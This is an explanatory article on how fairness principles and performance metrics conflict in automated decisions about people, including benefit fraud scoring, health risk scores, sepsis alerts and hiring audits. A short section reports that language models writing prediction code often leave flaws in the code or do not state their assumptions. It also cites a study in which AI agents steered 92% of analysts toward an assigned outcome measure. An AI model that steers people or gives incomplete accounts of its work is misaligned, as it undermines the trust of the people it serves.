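# Ethical guidelines and performance metrics in automated decisions about people: where they conflict and what evaluation should measure

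## What do ethical guidelines ask for, and what do performance metrics measure?

Public bodies and companies use statistical models to help make decisions about individual people, such as whose benefit claim to check again, which job applicant to interview, or which patient to see first. Such a model learns from past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. The model seldom settles a decision alone, so the term *decision system* covers the model, the rule for acting on its estimate, the staff who apply the rule, and the procedure for what happens next. The *decision subject* is the person the system decides about. *Stakeholders* are all those with an interest in the system, including decision subjects, caseworkers, managers, officials, vendors and the public.

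Engineers and buyers mostly judge these systems by *performance metrics*, numbers that come from comparing a model's outputs with recorded outcomes. Governments, standards bodies and companies have also published *ethical guidelines*, which set out principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Some of these are voluntary, and others are now part of the law. Understanding how the two fit together means answering three questions. When does meeting an ethical demand reduce performance? How can a system score well and still do harm? And why do people with a stake in a system sometimes reject one that has good scores, or approve one that hurts people? The answers depend on what the metrics count, which is easiest to see in a single case.

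### One application, step by step

Suppose a man who has lost his job applies for a benefit. His form goes into a database with whatever the agency already holds on him, and a model uses these data to produce a score, say 0.41. The model was trained on several years of old applications, each with a note of whether staff found an error in it. That note is the model's *target*, the recorded outcome it is trained to predict. The agency has picked a *threshold*, the score above which it acts. If the threshold is 0.35, the application gets a flag and a caseworker asks for payslips and a tenancy agreement. The agency then pays some days or weeks late if everything is in order, and otherwise corrects the amount or refuses.

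Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind for advances, the loans that support people until their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) that assesses the risk of each request before the advance is paid. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the department trained the model on past fraudulent claims for advances, the model assigns each request a risk score, and staff review those above the threshold. The sums are modest, but timing matters a lot to people still waiting for their first payment. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants, worth £0.8 billion in total, or roughly £570 each.

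The human check includes some safeguards. According to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), the employee who handles a referral sees no risk rating and is not told that a model produced the referral. The department also mixes high-risk referrals with control-group referrals, so that staff have less reason to assume wrongdoing. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and the refusal does not decide the underlying benefit claim. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, found that the department's use of such tools was still disputed five years after it began.

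### What the numbers count

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 applications, of which 700 contain errors, a *base rate* of 7%. Its model flags 80% of the applications with errors and 20% of those without.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Contains no error | 1,860 | 7,440 | 9,300 |
| Total | 2,420 | 7,580 | 10,000 |

Most of the common metrics are one of these counts divided by another, and what separates them is the choice of denominator.

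| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all applications that the model classed correctly | (560 + 7,440) / 10,000 | 80% |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Among applications with errors, the share flagged | 560 / 700 | 80% |
| False positive rate | Among applications without errors, the share flagged | 1,860 / 9,300 | 20% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applications as a share of everyone | 1,860 / 10,000 | 18.6% |
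| Precision | Among flagged applications, the share with errors | 560 / 2,420 | 23% |
| False discovery rate | Among flagged applications, the share without errors | 1,860 / 2,420 | 77% |

The same 1,860 people appear in the table as 20%, 18.6% and 77%, and all three figures are correct because each is a share of a different group. A manager may hear that the model wrongly flags one honest applicant in five, while a caseworker using the same system finds nothing wrong in about three out of four flagged files.

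Accuracy is the figure outsiders hear most often, but it is misleading here. If the agency scrapped the model and flagged nobody, it would be right about all 9,300 applications without errors and wrong about the 700 with them. Its accuracy would be 93%, thirteen points higher than the model's, even though it would find no errors. Statisticians call this the *accuracy paradox*. *Machine Learning–Based Short-Term Mortality Prediction Models for Patients With Cancer*, a review of medical models, gives a clinical example in which one patient in ten dies, so a model that predicts survival for everyone is 90% accurate but clinically useless. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors*, an education review, gives the same warning with the accuracy formula.

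The paradox arises because accuracy counts a missed error and a needless check as equally bad, so when errors are rare, needless checks dominate the score. An evaluation can weight the two differently. The model finds 560 errors that the agency would otherwise miss but causes 1,860 needless checks, so it is better than flagging nobody if catching one error matters more than avoiding about 3.3 needless checks. That depends on what an error costs the public and how a check affects a person waiting for money, and the table includes neither figure.

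Precision has a weakness of its own, which is that it moves with the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 7%, precision is 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.186), or 23%. Developers often test a model on a balanced set, where half the cases have the outcome, because rare outcomes are hard to learn from. On 10,000 applications of which 5,000 contain errors, the same model flags 4,000 correctly and 1,000 wrongly, so precision rises to 80%. Recall and the false positive rate do not change. Accuracy also stays at 80%, because this model is right equally often about both kinds of application, so it doesn't show that a much larger share of the flags caseworkers see will be wrong than in the test. The accuracy of the do-nothing rule does change. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* gives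 the example of a 1% base rate, where classing everyone as low risk is 99% accurate, compared with 50% on balanced data. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks developers to pair accuracy figures with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

Two further metrics measure the quality of the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the area under a plot of recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen application with an error has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Based on the counts above, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96. In 64% of such pairs (0.8 × 0.8), the model flagged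 only the application with the error, so it ranked the pair correctly. In 4% it flagged only the one without, and in the remaining 32% both fell on the same side of the threshold, so their order is unknown. A buyer also can't work out from the AUC alone how many people will be wrongly flagged, because that depends on the threshold and the base rate.

*Calibration* is how closely scores match the actual rate of errors. If 200 applications each receive a score of 30%, about 60 of them should contain errors. This matters when staff read the scores as probabilities. But if 7% of 10,000 applicants had errors in their applications, a model that gave every applicant a score of 7% would be perfectly calibrated overall and still not help staff choose whom to check.

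We know all four cells of the first table only because the caseload is invented. A real agency that checks only flagged applications sees the 560 and the 1,860 but not the 140 errors it missed, so it can calculate its precision but not its recall, false positive rate or accuracy. To estimate those, it has to check some applications that the model did not flag.

### What the guidelines ask for

Many bodies have issued principles for AI. Three sets are especially useful as reference points, and none of the three is binding.

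The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out seven requirements. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission convened, presented the guidelines in April 2019 after more than 500 comments on a draft. In July 2020 the group added a final assessment list, a checklist that developers and deployers use to assess themselves.

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted five principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A November 2023 revision updated the definition of an AI system. A broader revision in May 2024 added, among other things, that people must be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD now counts 47 adherents, which make a political commitment and are expected to do their best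 to follow the Recommendation.

The third set of guidelines is American. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including fairness. Version 1.0 is still the published text, but NIST is revising it, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is not yet clear how the revised version will word the fairness characteristic.

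| Demand | EU expert group | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly and safely | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of human rights and democratic values | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Part of human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced |
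| Openness and explanation | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Part of human rights and democratic values | No separate heading |
| Someone answers for the outcome | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Benefit to society | Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No separate heading |

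The expert group lists accuracy under robustness and safety, and NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for its other characteristics. Accuracy about people is therefore itself an ethical requirement, and conflicts are usually between two requirements on the same list. NIST gives examples, such as privacy techniques that lower accuracy when data are sparse, and adds that measuring a trade-off does not settle how to resolve it.

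The guidelines are fairly concrete about what the man whose application was flagged should get. Under the OECD text, he should get information that lets him understand and challenge an output that affects him. The expert group asks for accessible redress. But the OECD duty to explain the factors behind an output applies only "where feasible and useful", so an agency could tell him almost nothing and argue that it had complied.

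### How a principle becomes a number

No guideline of this kind includes a formula. To turn "treat applicants fairly" into a figure an auditor can check, someone has to choose a definition of fairness, which groups to compare, and how to compare them.

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) gives what it calls a simplified view of two conflicting definitions of fairness. Under the individual definition, the fairest model has the lowest error rates for the largest share of people, which amounts to maximising overall accuracy. Under the group definition, the fairest model has similar error rates across groups. Under the individual definition, the fairest policy for the caseload above is to flag nobody, which is 93% accurate. This strange result for a welfare agency is an example of the accuracy paradox.

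The group definition leaves more to decide, because a *group fairness measure* compares one rate between groups of people and the result depends on which rate is chosen. In one example, the 10,000 applications are split into two groups of 5,000, with 500 errors in group A and 200 in group B. The model has 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
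| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 900 | 960 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive share | 18% | 19.2% |
| False discovery rate | 69% | 86% |

The two groups have the same false positive rate, but group B has a higher false discovery rate, so a flag on someone in group B is considerably more likely to be a mistake. Another common measure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, where 1 means parity. The ratio depends on what counts as selection. The model flags 26% of group A and 22.4% of group B, so if selection means being flagged, the ratio is 0.86. If it means not being flagged, the rates are 74% and 77.6%, and the ratio is 0.95. Every entry in the table could also have been different if the auditor had split the applicants by age or district instead. NIST's framework leaves the choice of metric and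 cut-off to human judgment.

Some principles are hardly quantified at all. Sanderson and colleagues left accountability out of their catalogue, partly because it is hard to quantify. Research also seems to favour what can be measured. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics and concluded that the work often emphasises technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations. This judgement rests on a small number of papers, but one would expect papers at these conferences to put social and ethical considerations first.

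An exchange in the British parliament shows how much the wording of a question can affect the answer. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023 (the number of flags), what proportion staff had upheld (the precision), and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as age, sex or race (a group fairness measure). UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply gave none of the three figures. The Advances model does send requests to staff, but for a check before payment. The department evidently does not count this as a direct referral for investigation, so a question about those checks would have needed a different answer.

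## Can a model be accurate about the wrong thing?

A model can do well on every performance metric and still send help or scrutiny to the wrong people, because the metrics do not measure whether the recorded outcome matches what the decision-maker needs to know.

The benefit agency's target, for instance, is a note that staff found an error. That note is a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for what the agency cares about, which is money wrongly paid. Some errors cost the agency nothing. Staff also write notes only on the applications they check, so errors in the others go unrecorded. And a caseworker's phone call may prompt a claimant to correct a form before anyone notes an error, so the agency's own actions can change the outcome it records.

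### Cost as a stand-in for need

US health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex illnesses, offering dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used. The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Health systems use this prediction as a measure of need.

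The researchers had the scores, the inputs, the target and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

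Black and White patients with the same score had similar spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked by race whether the scores were calibrated to spending would have passed the algorithm. But an accurate forecast of spending understates how ill Black patients are, because they generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the difference, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, lower trust, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

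To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection in which healthier White patients above the cut-off gave up their places to sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which nobody knows when the score is computed, so *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) overstates what a new target can do when it describes this rise as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The change was smaller when the researchers trained three new models on different targets. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

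| Target | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions ranks worst when models are judged on predicting spending and best when they are judged on predicting illness. This is one reason a fairer system may involve no real loss of performance. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

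The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed only the model's target, to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

No metric based on cost could have revealed the problem. A second hospital could have identical claims and spending, patient for patient, even if its spending tracked illness equally well in both groups. Every metric computed from scores and costs would be the same at both hospitals. Telling them apart requires other data, such as diagnoses and blood tests.

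Adding more inputs doesn't help either, and when the target is a proxy, informative inputs can do harm. This contradicts a widely shared view, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that developers should use all the data they have because uninformative data do no harm. For example, distance from a clinic may predict low spending because people who live far away go less often. Including it would improve the cost forecast but push remote patients down the list, though they are no healthier.

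*Label bias*, the error that comes from training on a flawed proxy, also affects criminal justice. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. Its developer defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, a definition that counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

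Even a perfect measure is of limited use if it exists only for some people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, known as *selective labels*. A court can observe whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. Similarly, lenders see repayment only on loans they made, and employers see the work only of people they hired.

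Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of the 600 (15%) miss their court date. If none of the 400 detained defendants would have missed court, the rate for all 1,000 would be 9%, and if all of them would have, it would be 49%. The records are consistent with any rate in between. Similarly, a model's AUC or false positive rate on the 600 doesn't show how well it would perform on the 400.

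A model trained on the 600 defendants estimates risk only among people whom a judge already thought safe enough to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that developers believe they are answering a broader question. The difference matters most when judges notice things that the file leaves out. Suppose they release defendants with three earlier charges only if a relative comes to court to vouch for them. These defendants mostly return, so three earlier charges look harmless in the records, and the model gives a low risk score to the next defendant with three earlier charges, who has no relative in court.

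Statisticians can reweight the labelled cases to resemble the full set of cases, but that works only if the data include whatever drove the decision. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) addresses the common situation where they don't. Reweighting also needs some labelled cases of every kind, and if all judges detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no labelled cases of that kind.

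*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that fairness measures can be especially misleading when an evaluator computes them only on the labelled cases. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) report in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that, in consumer lending, disparities among approved applicants notably understated those among all applicants. D'Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, which is that the data for judging a new system come from the existing system it is meant to improve.

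In intensive care, the outcome a model is meant to predict can be unknown for most patients. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew or limited life support, or another terminal event such as organ failure occurred, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. If a developer counts these patients as bad outcomes, the model largely learns when doctors stopped treatment. The study instead used estimates from three to five experts per patient of the chance of recovery under continued care. Models with similar AUCs on the patients with known outcomes gave substantially different probabilities for the others. The experts may be wrong, so the study can't establish which model was right. But a hospital that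 chose between the models by AUC would not have seen that their predictions differed for most of its patients.

### Outcomes that past help has changed

Sometimes an agency records an outcome for everyone, but its earlier decisions about whom to help influenced those outcomes. This is called *decision dependency*. Let X be what the agency knows about a family, let Y be the recorded outcome, equal to 1 if things went badly, and let Y(0) be the outcome the family would have had without help. A model trained in the usual way estimates E[Y|X], the average recorded outcome among families with characteristics X. To decide whom to help, the agency needs E[Y(0)|X], the average outcome for the same families if none of them received help.

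Ranking families by their observed outcomes can give the opposite order from ranking them by their risk without help. In an invented caseload, type A families have a 50% risk of a bad outcome without help and 10% with it, and nearly all of them received help. Type B families have a 20% risk without help, and none received it.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Received help | 950 | 0 |
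| Bad outcomes among families with help | 95 | – |
| Bad outcomes among families without help | 25 | 200 |
| Recorded risk, E[Y\|X] | 12% | 20% |
| Risk without help, E[Y(0)\|X] | 50% | 20% |

A model that accurately predicts the records ranks B above A. The distortion equals the share of families that received help times the amount by which help lowered their risk. For type A, that is 0.95 × 40, or 38 percentage points, which reduces the recorded rate from 50% to 12%.

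The mistaken model scores higher on standard metrics. When tested against the records, a model that ranks type B families first has an AUC of 0.57, and one that ranks type A first has 0.43, which is worse than chance. When tested against the outcomes without help, the AUCs are 0.34 and 0.66. If the agency trusted the first comparison and moved its help from A to B, the expected number of bad outcomes among type A families would rise from 120 to 500. Nobody knows whether type B families would benefit, since none has ever had help.

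Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, set out a simple remedy, which is to train only on cases that received no help. In the example, 25 of the 50 type A families without help had bad outcomes, so the model learns 50% for A and 20% for B. In symbols:

E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X, T=0] = E[Y|X, T=0]

The first equals sign requires *ignorability*, meaning that among families with the same X, who received help is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. The second requires *consistency*, meaning that the recorded outcome of a family without help is its Y(0), and that helping one family does not change another's outcome. Every kind of family must also have some chance of going without help (*overlap*), or there would be no cases to average.

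Each assumption can fail. If the agency had helped all 1,000 type A families, it could learn nothing about their risk without help. With only 50 unhelped families, the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Caseworkers may also have left those 50 out because they saw on a visit that a grandmother had moved in, which nobody wrote down. The 50 would then be safer than other type A families, and the model would underestimate the risk. No test on the recorded data can rule this out.

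Testing the model needs care as well. The cases without help include 20 type B families for every type A family, so a score computed on them mostly reflects type B. The researchers use *doubly robust* estimation, which gives each case the value

ŝ₀(X) + (1 − T) / (1 − π(X)) × (Y − ŝ₀(X))

where ŝ₀(X) is a predicted risk without help and π(X) is the probability of receiving help. The second term corrects the prediction by using the errors on cases without help, weighted up to represent everyone. Suppose the prediction for type A was wrongly 40%. Among the 50 families without help it expects 20 bad outcomes and there were 25, an error of 5. Each family has a weight of 1/0.05, or 20, so the correction is 100 bad outcomes per 1,000 families, which brings the estimate to 50%. The method works if either the predictions or the probabilities of help are right, but it still needs ignorability.

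The researchers applied this to more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff "screen in" the calls they want investigated and screen out the rest. The models predicted whether there would be another call about the child within six months. The ordinary model did better than the one trained on screened-out calls when judged by recorded outcomes, but it did worse and underestimated risk when judged by the doubly robust estimates.

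Nobody can observe what would have happened to the investigated children without an investigation, so the researchers checked the models against later removals from home. If each model had screened in about half of calls, as the county did, the ordinary model would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which a child was later removed, while the alternative would have screened in 73% of them. The ordinary model's AUC for predicting removal was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the alternative's was 0.62. These checks are indirect because they rely on social workers' decisions as a guide to risk, but they agree with the doubly robust estimates.

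Decision dependency can also make a sound model look unfair. In an example from the same paper, a school offers tutoring at a time when girls have sports practice, and everyone who gets tutoring passes. A model that correctly predicts who would fail without a tutor then appears to make false positive errors about boys, because some of the boys the model flagged got tutoring and passed.

### Do language models notice?

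Analysts increasingly ask large language models to write prediction code, so the language model may determine the target. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether such code accounts for decision dependency. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description, a data dictionary and ten example rows for tasks in child welfare, health care and job training. Seven versions of the prompt ranged from no guidance to a full statement of the target, the assumption and the procedure. There were four datasets because the child-welfare records came in two versions. They ran each combination of model, prompt and dataset 30 times, which produced 9,240 responses. The table gives the share of responses whose code used a suitable method for estimating outcomes without intervention.

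| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain account of how decisions affect outcomes and how staff will use predictions | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Same plain account | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
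| Target, assumption and procedure | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, can evidently write the right code when given only a plain description of the setting. Without one, they often described the problem but left it in the code. This happened in 57% of their child-welfare responses, 40% in health care and 14% in job training. Of the 86 such child-welfare responses, 63 included an explicit warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning.

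Correct code can also rest on assumptions that the model doesn't state. When the models were instructed to train on untreated cases, only 21% of responses from the newer models and 2% from the older ones named any assumption behind that method. Human review may not solve this problem. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which each expert analyst's AI agent was randomly assigned an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the analysts chose that measure.

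The high score in job training may reflect familiarity with the dataset, which is famous in research on causal effects. The low score in health care probably matters less than it seems, because only 0.9% of the patients in those data were in the programme, so the two quantities are nearly equal for most kinds of patient. Nobody ran the code. A language model judged it instead, though its judgments of the newer models' code matched a human author's in 104 of 105 sampled cases. In health care, even code that passed the test would predict cost.

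### Testing the target

Social scientists have long measured *constructs*, which are quantities they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. Jacobs and Wallach apply social scientists' methods to decision systems. *Reliability* means that a measure gives similar results when repeated. Universal Credit's income calculation lacked it. The system added up wages over a one-month window set by the date of the person's claim, so £1,000 paid on 30 March and £1,000 paid on 29 April could count as a monthly income of £2,000. Recalculating the same person's income with different start dates would have exposed the fault.

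*Construct validity* is whether a measure captures the construct at all. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table applies them to cost as a measure of health need, based on their analysis and on figures from Obermeyer and colleagues.

| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since sicker patients cost more on average |
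| Content | Does the measure cover the construct and nothing else? | No, it also reflects access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures? | Only partly: it agrees with other cost models but less well with clinical measures |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | Yes, patients' race affects cost at the same level of illness |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes left out of the model? | Not equally: the same score goes with worse health in Black patients |
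| Hypothesis | Does it reproduce known findings? | Poorly: average scores are nearly equal, though Black patients average 1.9 chronic conditions and White patients 1.2 |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier White patients |

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues turn the idea into questions for an agency to answer before it builds anything. What would staff ask an oracle that knew the future? How does the available outcome differ from what they would ask about, and for whom? Can staff observe the outcome regardless of what they decide, and does their decision change it? Some of these questions have reached health care, where *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

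Researchers disagree about how much such a test would catch. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the health-care algorithm, because cost is a good measure of how much care people use. That is true if the evaluator takes use of care as the construct, but if the construct is need, cost fails most of the aspects above. The result therefore depends on someone naming the construct first, but Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that an audit often begins after an institution has settled the objective.

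The test also requires a second, better measure, which may not exist. An industry review of ten widely used health algorithms assessed them by how accurately they predicted costs, so it could not have found the fault. Validity is also a matter of degree, with no agreed pass mark, and people disagree about what some constructs, such as fairness, mean.

Choosing a target that avoids the selective labels problem can introduce bias. In child welfare, removal from home is a fairly direct sign of serious harm, but agencies record it only for families they investigate. The Allegheny study used repeat calls to the hotline because agencies record these for every family, investigated or not. But people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour than other families at the same level of actual risk, so repeat calls are a biased proxy for harm.

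## What harms do averages and audit pass marks hide?

A model can have the right target and good summary figures and still fail many of the people it scores. A good AUC, for example, can hide such failures in hospital warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly.

### What an AUC leaves out

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests with a combined cohort of 922,754 and got 0.65. A 2021 test, summarised in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, found an AUC of 0.63. In that test, the model missed 67%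 of the patients who developed sepsis (a recall of 33%), and for each patient it flagged correctly, it flagged about seven wrongly (a precision of 12%). Even if Epic's AUC had held up, hospitals could not have worked out either figure from it.

One possible reason for the gap is that the first version used antibiotics as an input. Its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. That would improve its test results, but the warning would be of little use to the doctor.

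In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

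| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that gives 60% recall (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC and a third of Oregon's false positive rate, but its flags are less likely to be right than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. The thresholds also differ widely. Michigan missed 40% of cases at a threshold of 14 and would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37.

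The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count came back, because the model can't reliably score patients that early without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model's recall there falls from 60% to 42%.

One patient can set off many alerts for staff to deal with, because the sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each alert followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

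In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on the unit of counting. They ran the model's second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where clinicians did not see the scores. The usual method, which takes each patient's highest score, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

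The usual evaluation method overstates the model's accuracy because it uses hindsight. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce interruptions for staff, cut the hourly AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct alerts. The drop may be smaller where hospitals tune the model, since Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over a 12-hour window.

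A model can miss a larger share of cases in the group for which its AUC is higher. In the Boston data, the AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. But at a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases among the younger patients, compared with 67% among the older ones. Among patients without sepsis, it gave false alerts to 0.8% of the younger group and 32% of the older group.

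### How failing jobs disappear in a passing total

Hiring auditors usually compare the selection rates of different groups. A widely used pass mark is the *four-fifths rule*, from US federal guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of *adverse impact*, meaning that a selection method screens out one group much more than another. Investigators also check whether the gap is statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance. A failing ratio can prompt an investigation but does not by itself make the method illegal, because an employer can defend a method that is job-related and necessary for the business.

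The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, scheduled final action for November 2026 on rescinding parts of the guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers will remain liable for adverse impact even if the guidelines are rescinded. The ratio also remains the standard measure in audits, and it has a weakness unrelated to its legal status.

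Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job 2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 119 of 400 (29.8%) | 1.08 |

The tool's ratio is below 0.8 in each job, but when an auditor pools the jobs, Black applicants pass slightly more often than white ones. This reversal, called *Simpson's paradox*, happens because most of the Black applicants applied for job 1, where it is easier to pass. If Black applicants had passed at the white rate in each job, 170 would have passed instead of 119, a shortfall of 51 that the pooled ratio hides.

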